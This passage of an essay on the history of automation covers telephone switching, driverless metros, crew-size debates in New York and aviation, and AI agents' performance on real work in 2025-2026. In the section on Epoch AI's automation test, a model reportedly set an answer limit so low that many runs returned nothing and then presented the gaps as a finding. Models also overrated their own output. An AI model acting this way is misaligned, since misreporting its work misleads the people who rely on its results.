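2. The caller dials 2. The dial sends two electrical pulses, which raise the arm two rows. The arm then sweeps along the row until it finds a free path to a second selector, which serves numbers beginning with 2.
3. The caller dials 5, and the second selector finds a path to the hundred lines beginning with 25.
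4. The last two digits both control one final switch. Three pulses raise its arm three rows, and seven pulses turn it to the seventh contact, which is line 2537.
5. The switch checks whether the line is busy and, if not, rings it. When the caller hangs up, the arms return to their starting positions.

The first such exchange in the United States opened in 1892, so unsupervised operation came less than two years after the patent. Purple Motes' *upgrading U.S. telephone network technology* (2010) places the exchange in La Porte, Indiana. The machine joined the wires, but the caller took over part of the operator's job. In a history of switching from the Richmond Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank, a historian explains the Bell companies' reluctance by saying that "the customer was actually doing work".

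### A business designed for operators

AT&T began experimenting with automatic equipment in 1902. Early trials saved little money and gave no better service than operators did. Its engineers needed about another decade of testing to match operators' speed and accuracy. In 1917 they advised AT&T's regional companies to switch to automatic equipment in large cities with several exchanges.

Feigenbaum and Gross argue that automating telephone operators' work took more than a better switch. They map the connections among call switching and 14 other parts of the business, from payphones to regulators, and find that switching had the most.

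Numbering is the clearest example. Subscribers in large cities had an exchange name and four digits, such as "Main 2537". A caller could say this to an operator but could not dial a name. AT&T solved this by printing letters beside the numbers on the dial, so that callers could dial the first three letters of the exchange, in this case 6-2-4. But Adams and Beach both become 2-3-2, so a city with exchanges by those names would have to rename one of them. The company also had to issue new directories and replace the telephones.

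Billing had relied on the A operator's tickets, so exchanges needed another way to monitor calls. They also needed new arrangements for emergencies and directory enquiries, and sometimes a new building. Dial callers still had to reach people on manual exchanges, which required equipment that could connect the two systems. Replacing wages with machinery changed the company's accounts, and the company needed regulators' approval to change its prices. The companies used newspapers, radio, film previews and demonstrations to teach customers to dial, and some customers resented having to do it.

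Preparing one exchange took two or three years, but the changeover took a few minutes, usually at midnight on a Saturday, when technicians cut the wires to the old switchboard.

In Feigenbaum and Gross's model of this argument, every activity in the firm includes one shared task, here switching. Automating the shared task lowers the cost of each activity by α/2. Each activity also costs β less when its own task and the shared task use the same technology, whether manual or automatic. A firm that automates only the shared task therefore saves α/2 but loses β on each activity. If β is larger than α/2, the firm loses money even if the machine is free, so it must convert everything or wait. The argument is coherent in the model, but Feigenbaum and Gross don't estimate α or β for AT&T.

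The early trials also support a simpler explanation for part of the delay, which is that the core task got harder as the network grew. Connecting 99 telephones was easy by 1891, but connecting any two telephones in a large city quickly and accurately was not. The historical record doesn't show how many of the first 30 years were due to this and how many to interdependence.

### What changed when a city converted

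AT&T had no complete list of conversions, so Feigenbaum and Gross used a company list of 164 large cities and reviewed more than 26,000 newspaper pages, since local papers told readers when to start dialling. They found 688 cities that had converted at least partly by April 1940, and matched these to census records from 1910 to 1940. To estimate the effects, they compared changes over the same years in cities that had converted and cities that had not, allowing for population and for trends within each state. They focused on cities of up to 100,000 people, which usually converted all at once.

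The number of women working as operators fell by between a third and a half. Feigenbaum and Gross say nearly 50 percent, but their estimate of −0.443 in logarithms works out at about 36 percent. After conversion, telephone companies employed more clerks, mechanics, electrical engineers and managers, and fewer electricians. This fits Feigenbaum and Gross's account of a wider reorganisation, although most of these towns had very few workers in any of those jobs. The company documents are stronger evidence of what had to change.

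The operators who remained handled the exceptions, along with long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies. They were older on average, because the company needed experienced people for this work.

### Why large cities came first

The number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of subscribers. With N subscribers there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 45,000 subscribers make just over a billion. Feigenbaum and Gross assume that the cost of manual switching rises with the number of pairs. Suppose a machine costs F to install and saves s per pair. It pays for itself when

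sN²/2 > F, or N > √(2F/s).

For the machine to pay for itself in a town a tenth the size, s has to be 100 times larger or F 100 times smaller. The actual disadvantage of small towns was less than this, because they needed smaller, cheaper switches.

The assumption about costs is also too strong if each person makes about as many calls in a large network as in a small one. The industry went from 15.5 employees per million calls in 1902 to 12.0 in 1917, although the number of telephones had grown almost fivefold and nearly all switching was still manual. Growth in small towns may have hidden rising costs in the cities, but the national figures don't show costs running out of control.

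City size still predicted conversion very well. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the sample had converted at least one exchange. The share was 79 percent for the next 50, 31 percent for cities ranked 101 to 500, and 7 percent for the rest. Dial service reached 32 percent of Bell telephones in 1930 and 60 percent in 1940, despite a slowdown during the Depression. Wartime copper shortages then stopped new installations almost completely. The last place to convert, Santa Catalina Island off California, had about 2,000 people.

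The independent companies that competed with Bell were an exception to this pattern. The Richmond Fed notes that automatic switching flourished first in the small towns and rural areas where they operated. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute this to the trouble small exchanges had staffing a switchboard around the clock. An automatic switch could be worthwhile in a village, despite the much smaller market, because it provided night service that nobody had been offering, whereas in a city it had to be cheaper than a room full of operators.

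### Monopoly or cheap labour?

Some historians blame AT&T. *Telephomania* (2014) describes one tradition that celebrates the company as an innovator and another that accuses it of holding back innovation. Farley, in *Tom Farley’s Landline Telephone History*, argues that competition from Strowger's successor company forced Bell to catch up in switching, which it didn't really do until the 1940s. Galambos (2011), in *Theodore N. Vail and the Role of Innovation*, by contrast credits Vail, AT&T's chief executive, with reorganising the company so that it could innovate over the long term.

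Monopoly is a poor explanation for the first delay. Bell's original patents expired in 1894, thousands of competitors entered, and by 1907 Bell's share of telephones had fallen to 51 percent. Bell kept its operators throughout this competition and began converting only after a 1913 settlement with the government had effectively made it a regulated monopoly.

Feigenbaum and Gross add that regulation limited AT&T's return on capital, which gave it a reason to buy machines and use the expense to justify higher prices. They also note that Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to convert and Australia from 1912 to 1991. The delay was therefore not peculiar to AT&T, but both countries had state-run monopolies, so the comparison doesn't show how fast competing companies would have converted. Monopoly may well have slowed conversion in the later decades.

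Cheap labour is another possible reason for the delay, since most operators were young women with few better-paid alternatives. But AT&T complained internally of rising wages and too few suitable applicants. In a 1930 memo, it warned that at the current rate of growth it would soon need most of the young women in American cities. Feigenbaum and Gross found that cities where more young women had jobs, their measure of a tight labour market, did not convert earlier. This test only compares cities, so it cannot rule out that low wages delayed conversion everywhere.

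Their companion study, *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024), found that cities where operators had unionised by 1920 were about 9 percentage points more likely to have converted by 1940. Labour relations may have mattered, but population explained nearly ten times as much of the variation.

### What happened to the operators

The companion study also traces individual women. Most changed their surnames when they married, which makes them hard to find in the next census, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from the genealogy site FamilySearch. They followed about 27,500 operators for ten years, starting in 1920 or 1930, and compared most of them with working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhoods.

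Operators whose cities converted were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators a decade later, about a third below the rate elsewhere. Those over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Women who still worked were in occupations that paid about 5 percent less than those of former operators in other cities. In a government survey of 78 displaced operators published in 1933, 18 were back with the telephone company after a year, 33 had found work in other industries, and the remaining third or so had done neither.

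Young women who entered the labour market later did better. Feigenbaum and Gross studied white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the group from which AT&T recruited most operators. Conversion removed about 1.5 percent of this group's jobs. The share of the group employed in secretarial work grew by 0.5 percentage points and the share in restaurant work by 0.8, which made up most of the loss. Much of the new secretarial work was in local industries that had not employed secretaries before.

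About 40 percent of these women worked, and that share hardly changed. It rose by an estimated 0.03 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.8 either way. The lost operator jobs amounted to 0.66 points, so the data fit full replacement by other jobs better than no replacement, but don't quite rule out no replacement. Employment did fall after conversion in the cities the Depression hit hardest.

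### What the core would have predicted

A forecaster in 1891 who considered only the physical task of connecting wires would have been right that machines would take over. Machines have connected every local call in the old Bell System since 1978. AT&T's engineers were also right in 1917 to expect that a large city could manage with far fewer operators.

Small competitors adopted the switch first, and AT&T waited 28 years after the patent. The same forecaster would probably have expected the change within a few years, starting with the richest company. The cost of the switch would also have been a poor estimate of the cost of converting, because it left out the telephones, the directories, the buildings and training for millions of callers.

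Even the number of operators would have been a misleading guide to the progress of automation. Telephone companies employed about 135,000 operators in 1920, just after AT&T began converting to dial service, and 182,000 in 1930, when almost a third of Bell telephones had dials. By 1940 the number had fallen to 153,000, but another 41,000 ran private switchboards for hotels, hospitals and other employers, up from 6,000 in 1920. In total, the United States had about 38 percent more telephone operators in 1940 than in 1920.

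## Driverless trains and two-pilot cockpits

AT&T took decades to convert its exchanges because it had built its whole business around operators. Metro railways are a cleaner test of this kind of explanation because cities open new lines and convert old ones in the same years, with much the same equipment.

A metro driver's core task is to start the train, keep a safe distance from the one ahead, and stop at the right point at the platform. The rails steer the train and no other traffic uses the track, so engineers automated this part of the job long before anyone could build a driverless car.

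### From a driver to an empty cab

RATP Group's *Automated metros* (2026), a brochure from the company that runs the Paris metro, describes four grades of automation:

| Grade | Who moves and stops the train | Who works the doors | Who deals with incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Automatic system | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Automatic system | Attendant on board | Attendant on board |
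| 4 | Automatic system | Automatic system | Control centre |

London's Docklands Light Railway is a grade 3 line. Only grade 4 lines count as unsupervised, because their control centre staff look after the whole line and nobody stands ready to drive a particular train.

London's Victoria line, which opened in 1968, was the first complete metro line to run at grade 2. The operator closed the doors and pressed two buttons, and the train drove itself to the next station. Coded electrical pulses in the rails set its speed limit, and the train braked if it stopped receiving them.

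Newer systems use radio. Each train reports its position, and a computer sends back the point that it must not pass. Equipment on board then works out when to brake. A train moving at speed v, with brakes that slow it at a rate b, needs a stopping distance of

d = v² / 2b.

A train travelling at 54 kilometres per hour (15 metres per second) and braking at 1 metre per second squared needs about 113 metres to stop. The control system adds a safety margin and applies the brakes itself if the train is going too fast to stop in time. It never has to recognise the train ahead by sight, so it avoids the perception problem that has troubled driverless cars.

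RATP tested automatic driving in 1952. By 1979 trains ran automatically on 90 percent of the Paris network, with staff still on board. Kobe in Japan opened a line with no staff on the trains in 1981, and Lille in France followed in 1983. Trains without staff therefore came 29 years after the Paris tests and 13 years after the Victoria line opened.

### How many lines have no staff on board

At the end of 2023, 60 cities had at least one grade 4 line, up from 13 in 2000, according to *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) from the International Association of Public Transport (UITP). About 116 of the world's 831 metro lines (14 percent) were grade 4, with a total length of 2,279 kilometres, or 11 percent of the world's metro length. *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, a 2026 study from RATP's international business, RATP Dev, gives a total length of more than 2,300 kilometres, about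 1,000 of them in China. That figure looks conservative, because Riyadh has opened six automated lines since UITP's count.

UITP's own forecasts of this growth were reasonable. International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025* reported a prediction made when only 53 such lines existed, and the world passed 2,200 kilometres two years early. UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020) was too optimistic. It counted 1,026 kilometres at the end of 2018 and expected the total to triple by 2023 if confirmed projects kept to plan, but the total only slightly more than doubled.

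Nearly all of this length was newly built. The best-known lines converted to driverless operation are Nuremberg's U2, lines 1 and 4 in Paris, and Lyon's line B. They add up to roughly 55 kilometres, or between 2 and 3 percent of the total. Including the few others, such as a converted stretch in Sydney, would probably leave the share below 5 percent.

### Converting Paris line 1

Line 1 opened in 1900 and was carrying about 750,000 passengers a day when RATP decided to automate it. The project took nearly ten years. Churchill (2012), who managed it, gives the timetable in *The automation of Paris subway line 1 contributes to on-going modernisation*. A feasibility study began in January 2003, and RATP's board approved the plan in April 2004. Work on the line started in the autumn of 2007. The first automatic trains carried passengers on 3 November 2011, running in between trains with drivers,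 and RATP completed the changeover in 2012.

RATP chose line 1 partly because its signalling and most other systems were due for replacement anyway. But the trains dated only from 1997, so RATP moved them to line 4, which needed newer trains at about that time.

Converting the line to driverless trains cost €600 million, according to Rail Engineer's *Paris Metro Line 1*. New trains cost €400 million and control and communications equipment €150 million, which leaves about €50 million for platform-edge doors, or €2 million for each of the 25 stations. RATP would have had to replace some of this equipment even if it had kept the drivers, so removing them cost less than €600 million.

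The platform doors were the cheapest part of the project and one of the hardest. Builders had to strengthen platforms that were not designed for the load, and they worked at night so that trains could run by day. Each station closed for a weekend while the concrete dried. RATP said it had converted the line without interrupting service, but ClearSy's *Opening and closing Screen Doors Line 1 Paris* (2020) reports that whole sections closed at times such as Sunday mornings, for up to several months, with replacement buses. Churchill acknowledges closures and says that 0.7 percent of passengers had to change their journeys.

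The platform doors also created a new danger, because a passenger on a curved platform could be trapped between them and the closed train. Drivers had watched for this kind of accident and for falls between the train and the platform, and RATP had to replace their watching with hardware. It fitted a rubber-toothed step below the platform edge to catch anyone who slipped, and a bar that a trapped passenger can push to open the doors. At the ends of the Bastille platforms, where the gaps are widest, laser sensors stop the train from leaving if they detect someone.

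The driver's other duties needed substitutes too:

- **Doors.** They open automatically and close after a set time, which the control centre can change.
- **Passengers.** Every car has cameras and an alarm. Pulling the alarm brings up pictures of that car in the control centre, and the train continues to the next station, where staff can reach it.
- **Faults and evacuation.** RATP stationed mobile teams every four or five stations to reach a train in trouble, so five or six teams can cover the line.

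Line 1 had about 250 drivers. RATP began explaining its plans to staff and unions in 2002 and signed a first agreement in July 2004. It signed two more in December 2007, one of which covered the drivers' jobs. Drivers could move to another line, train for more senior work in the control centre or stations, or, if near retirement, stay until the changeover and then leave.

RATP reports that service regularity rose from 79 percent to 98 percent. Much of that gain may have come from the platform doors rather than automatic driving, and the doors would have helped a line with drivers as well. Before the conversion, people on the track and obstructed train doors had caused 72 percent of the line's delays. If platform doors had prevented all of those incidents, and regularity had improved in proportion, it would have reached 79 + 0.72 × 21, or about 94 percent. That is an upper limit, because platform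 doors can't prevent every obstruction.

### Why new lines came first

RATP opened line 14 in 1998 with no staff on its trains, 14 years before it finished converting line 1. The two lines share an operator, regulators and many passengers, so ignorance of the technology, national law and public distrust are poor explanations for the gap. Unlike line 1, line 14 started without old platforms, trains with years of service left, or drivers who needed other jobs. These are the same kind of connections that slowed AT&T, and they mattered long after trains could drive themselves.

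Converting a metro line to driverless operation still takes years, even for experienced operators. Work on line 4 began in 2016 and ended in late 2023. The regional transport authority voted in 2022 to automate line 13, and Railway News' *Siemens Automates Paris Metro Line 13 with GoA4* (2025) reports that Siemens won the contract in August 2025 for work starting in 2027. RATP expects to finish by 2035. By then it plans to operate 16 metro lines in Paris, 11 of them still with drivers.

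The cost of rebuilding probably explains most of this delay, especially because trains and signalling can last 30 or 40 years and replacing them early wastes money. Safety approval was a smaller obstacle on line 1, where testing began in May 2011 and final approval came that November. The labour talks lasted years, but engineers were designing and testing equipment at the same time. Public distrust seems to explain even less. Passengers have used driverless metros for more than 40 years, although an executive at the engineering firm AECOM told RATP Dev that some Americans feel insecure on a train with no staff.

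Because every old line has both old platforms and existing drivers, the comparison cannot separate their effects. RATP also picked a favourable line to convert first, so line 1 may make conversion look easier than it usually is.

New metro lines are not always driverless. Between the end of 2020 and the end of 2023, the world's metros grew by 3,161 kilometres, and driverless lines grew by roughly 980. Even if all of the driverless growth was new track, about 69 percent of the added length still had staff on its trains. RATP Dev, which sells driverless operation, says it is increasingly the baseline for new projects. Some of the staffed length was added to older lines, and extensions usually have to use the existing line's system.

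### New York's conductors

New York is arguing about whether a subway train needs one worker or two, which is an earlier step than removing the driver. Most trains have an operator, who drives, and a conductor, who works the doors. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the subway, has used one-person crews on some services since 2005, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Hochul Will Veto Controversial Bill Mandating Two Operators on Most Subway Trains* (2025).

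In 2025 the state legislature passed a bill that would have required a second worker on trains that have only one and on future lines. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it that December, saying it would cost up to $10 million a year and limit the benefits of new trains and signals, Progressive Railroading reported. In June 2026 both houses passed a narrower bill, which would preserve two-person crews only where they already exist (Stark-Miller 2026, *Subway staffing*). Hochul again had to decide whether to sign it.

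The Transport Workers Union argues for the conductor on safety grounds, and its president, John Samuelsen, called two workers "a necessity for safety" in an interview quoted in Railway Supply's *Hochul vetoes two-person subway crews mandate for NYC*. My Hometown Today's *Hochul rejects union-backed $10M bill requiring two-person subway crews* reports that the unions also see a liability problem. Experience in Paris supports part of the unions' case, because RATP had to install a lot of equipment to replace one person who watched the platform.

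Opponents reply that most of the world manages with fewer people. Reinvent Albany's *Memo of Opposition* (2026) says that 94 percent of trains in major transit systems have one operator or none, and that a two-person rule could waste more than $10 billion of investment in modern signals. Marron Institute's *Research on Subway Operators Influences New York Governor* gives the same percentage for lines, not trains, from a dataset of more than 400 lines compiled at New York University. These figures show that one-person crews are workable in many cities, but not that they would be as safe on New York's longest trains and most sharply curved platforms. New York has run both one-person and two-person services for 20 years, and comparing injuries on the two would give either side better evidence.

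Hochul's $10 million was the cost of adding workers under the 2025 bill. The Citizens Budget Commission, a fiscal watchdog, estimated that switching to one-person trains could eventually save more than $440 million a year, according to the Marron Institute's *Two-Person Crews on NYC Subways*. The 2026 bill would avoid most of the cost of adding workers but prevent most of the savings from one-person trains.

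A veto would not remove the conductors, because the union's contract also requires two workers on many trains. That contract is under negotiation. The Chief's *Local 100 contract agreement with MTA rejected by union's executive committee* (2026) reports that local union leaders rejected a proposed deal in November, mainly because of tougher penalties for absenteeism.

### One pilot at the controls

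Airliners still have two pilots, and old platforms cannot explain why. In June 1965 a British European Airways Trident made the first automatic touchdown on a flight with paying passengers. Radio beams from the ground give the autopilot its direction and angle of descent, and a radio altimeter measures height over the last few metres so that the aircraft can raise its nose before landing. The Trident had three sets of control equipment, so that two could override a faulty third. Airbus has since flown an A350 that taxied, took off and landed itself. FLYER's *EASA report undermines single pilot airline ops... for now* shows its two pilots with their hands hovering over the controls.

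Long flights carry extra pilots so that some can rest, which gives airlines a reason to want smaller crews. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on two ways to reduce them: extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while another rested, and single-pilot operations, in which one person would fly the whole way. The researchers concluded in June 2025 that, with current cockpits, safety equal to that of two pilots "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated", according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025). This finding does not establish how much more dangerous one pilot would be.

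AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the main risks as incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking between pilots. Automatic landing addresses none of these directly, and the second pilot's most valuable work is often noticing that something is wrong with the first pilot.

A rough calculation shows how valuable. A traditional rule in aviation medicine allows a pilot to fly if the risk of sudden incapacitation is below about 1 percent a year, or 0.01 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 1.1 in a million per hour. The rule assumes that incapacitation is critical during only a tenth of the flight, near take-off and landing, and that the other pilot saves the aircraft in 99 of every 100 such cases. The risk of a fatal accident is then

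0.0000011 × 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 1.1 in a billion per flight hour,

which is close to the limit that regulators set for catastrophic technical failures. With nobody else on the flight deck, an automatic system would have to save about 999 of every 1,000 aircraft whose pilot collapsed. It would have to detect the collapse, choose an airport, deal with air traffic control and land. Garmin has sold a system for some small aircraft since 2020 that can do much of this in an emergency, but an airliner would need far stronger evidence that it works nearly every time. Even then, it would not replace the colleague who catches an ordinary mistake.

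EASA wants better cockpits before it reconsiders the rules for flying alone during the cruise. These cockpits would need systems to manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, recognise security threats and provide automatic backups, according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*. AFM reports that EASA described single-pilot flight as "not foreseeable in the next decade". Dubois writes in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* that advanced projects such as Airbus's Dragonfly may stay in research for some years.

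Airbus accepted the conclusions and said that, for the foreseeable future, safety means "a well-rested and competent human pilot in command" of a robust system, with pilots remaining at the heart of operations. This commits Airbus to a human in command, but not to a particular number of pilots in the cockpit. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots and so has jobs to protect, called the report a "reality check" and warned that the motives for smaller crews remained.

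## Software and office work: AI agents in 2025 and 2026

Most of what programmers and office workers handle is already in a computer, and automating their work doesn't require rebuilding platforms or protecting passengers. The core of the work is purely informational, since it turns a written request into a program, a report or a reply. If reducing a task to its core ever gives a good forecast of how hard it is to automate, it should do so here.

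Machines first performed this core convincingly in 2021, when OpenAI presented a model that wrote short working programs from English descriptions. Companies now use agents, which are language models connected to tools. An agent can open files, run a program, read the error message and try again without human input between steps.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, rates agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. It pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. Agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve relating each agent's chance of success to the time people took. The task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent is the agent's time horizon. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works. An agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes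 a two-hour task much faster than a person would.

In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

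The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But if the people METR hired were unusually fast or slow, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

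Fifty percent is also a lenient standard. In the simplest version of the curve, an agent with horizon T succeeds at a task of length t with odds of

p / (1 − p) = T / t.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress, used this relation in a 2025 essay. A one-hour horizon at 50 percent success becomes 15 minutes at 80 percent, where the odds are 4 to 1, which matched METR's measurement. At 99 percent, where the odds are 99 to 1, it becomes less than a minute. If the same relation held for an agent with a 27-hour horizon at 50 percent, the agent would manage tasks of nearly seven hours at 80 percent and about 16 minutes at 99 percent. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent figure, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

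An agent's failures are concentrated in certain tasks, however. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. An employer who can tell which tasks are in the first group can hand them over with confidence.

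METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR makes them self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so that they are fair to people and agents with no prior knowledge of the project. It compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. A time horizon therefore measures performance on the core of a job, with most of the context deliberately removed.

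### Inside the AI companies

The companies that build these models use them heavily to write code. In October 2024 Google's chief executive said AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. Two years later its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, reported that AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI now writes most of the code at the other leading laboratories.

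AI also does a growing share of the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By OpenAI's count that autumn, the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. The computing costs OpenAI less than list price, but the company could presumably sell the same capacity to customers.

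In 2026, METR estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

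A forecaster who in 2021 reduced programming to turning descriptions into code would have predicted well, because within five years AI was writing most of the code at the companies best placed to use it.

### The same agents on real assignments

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a second report published on 18 November, estimates how often agents completed real tasks from OpenAI's researchers without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

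Agents succeeded at 79 percent of assignments to monitor training runs, but at only 25 percent of those to write the code that serves finished models to users. Serving code probably has to work with many other systems at once, and small inefficiencies in it are expensive, whereas monitoring a training run mostly means noticing when a number goes wrong.

These rates are far below what METR's horizons suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the two at 80 percent reliability. An extrapolation from benchmarks gives the best models in September a horizon of 26.7 hours. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's in-house figure, which would therefore be about 12 minutes. Part of the gap arises because the extrapolation uses the strongest model from any company. When Naam matches the models, the ratio is still 33.

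Some of the remaining gap may come from the choice of tasks. Researchers can give an agent a task that nobody could complete, an objection Naam answers in an addendum, and they probably assign harder work as the agents improve. Both would make agents look less successful in-house than they are, but neither is likely to account for a factor of 33.

A company can automate most of its coding without automating most of its programming work. At Google DeepMind, AI wrote most of the code, but Decrypt reported that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Suppose an engineer explains what a change is for, rejects the agent's first plan, and corrects one line out of 200. AI has then written 99.5 percent of the code, but the change still needed an engineer. The share of changes that need a person is more useful for forecasting jobs than the share of code AI writes.

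METR has also studied whether the maintainers of software projects would accept code that passes automated tests. In a 2025 study, a Claude model attempted 18 tasks from open-source projects, and 38 percent of its attempts passed the maintainers' tests. None could be used without further work, because the code lacked its own tests, was poorly formatted or was untidy. In a larger study, published in March 2026, four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests.

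Maintainers don't always agree with each other or with themselves. When the same four reviewed human-written changes that the projects had accepted, they approved only 68 percent. METR allowed for this in its estimate of one half. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025, so a repeat today would probably find a smaller gap. Most of what the tests missed was whether the next programmer could understand and maintain the code. This resembles Amazon's rule that a stowed item must be visible to whoever comes to pick it.

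### Epoch's own office

In October 2026, Epoch AI ran its first test of how far it could automate its own work (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It tested six models on 11 tasks drawn from its staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The staff graded the results by the standards they apply to employees, and a score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, averaging 65 percent.

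Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that they would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces if a person had submitted it, so the 65 percent figure does not mean that the work was two-thirds done. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22 percent of runs returned nothing, then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphics but produced a cluttered chart where a staff designer drew a simple one.

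The second round came out on 17 November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better human work, so asking a model to check itself would not have caught these problems.

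With so few tasks, one strict grader could shift the averages, and the staff may not be neutral judges of agents that could replace them. But they judged whether a colleague could use the work, which is the standard that matters to an employer.

EconoTimes' *Rox's Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%* (2026) reports a similar pattern in sales work. Rox, a company that sells AI for sales teams, tested 49 models on 36 tasks. Leading models scored 85 to 91 percent on average but fully completed only about 30 percent of the tasks. Both can be true because fully completing a task means meeting every requirement. If a task has ten requirements and a model independently meets each one 90 percent of the time, it meets all ten in about 35 percent of attempts (0.9¹⁰).

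### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether a paying client would accept an AI agent's work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs built it from 240 projects that professionals had completed for money, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent did at least as well.

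The best agent scored 2.5 percent when the index first appeared in 2025. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, or 38 of 240 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of the improvement came from giving the newer agents up to 24 hours, a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised each draft before submission.

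The remaining 84 percent fell short mostly because the work was not good enough. Missing context explains little, since the agents had the same brief and files as the freelancers. Fable 5's redesign of an engagement ring, for example, looked convincing at first glance, but the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture of a renovated bathroom with an image generator and submitted it, but its actual 3D model was untextured and misshapen.

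Judging this work is almost as hard as doing it. The developers built an automated judge and tuned it on older models, but it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 percent, while human judges gave the model 6.25 percent. Catching the fake bathroom required opening the 3D file and looking at it, and agents are still weak at operating 3D software.

The results also limit how far METR's measure applies outside software. Agents don't succeed less often on the projects that take people longer. They finish some digital art and coding work in minutes when a person would need hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. A time horizon depends on longer tasks being harder, so it has little meaning for this mixture of work.

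### The emails that still need an answer

Ho began a 2025 essay by asking why people still spend a good part of the day on email when most emails take much less than an hour to write and language models write fluent ones in seconds. He went through some emails he had received over the previous year and noted what would have stopped an AI from answering each. The last column of the table sorts his reasons into missing context, missing authority and missing skill.

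| Email | What the AI lacked | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A possible job and a chat about it | Whether he was interested, and when he was free | Context and authority |
| Follow-up to a conversation about a project | What the two people had said | Context |
| Request for feedback on someone's work | Expertise in the topic | Skill |
| Request for advice about Epoch's kind of work | What the work is like, and how Epoch operates | Context, some of it tacit |

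The email about a job shows how these obstacles combine. A model can easily recognise that the sender wants a conversation and write a polite reply. With access to Ho's calendar, it could also suggest a time. But how keen the reply should sound depends on whether Ho wants the job, which no file records and he may not decide until he is writing the reply. Even if the model guessed correctly, sending the reply would commit an hour of his time and tell an outsider that he might leave his employer, so a human assistant would ask him first.

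A model that wrote better would solve none of these problems. Ho points out that supplying the missing context for all his email might mean recording his in-person conversations, which raises privacy and security questions unrelated to language models.

**Missing context** also explains some of the maintainers' rejections, since a project's conventions are often known only to the people who run it. Connecting an agent to a company's files and messages helps when someone has written the context down.

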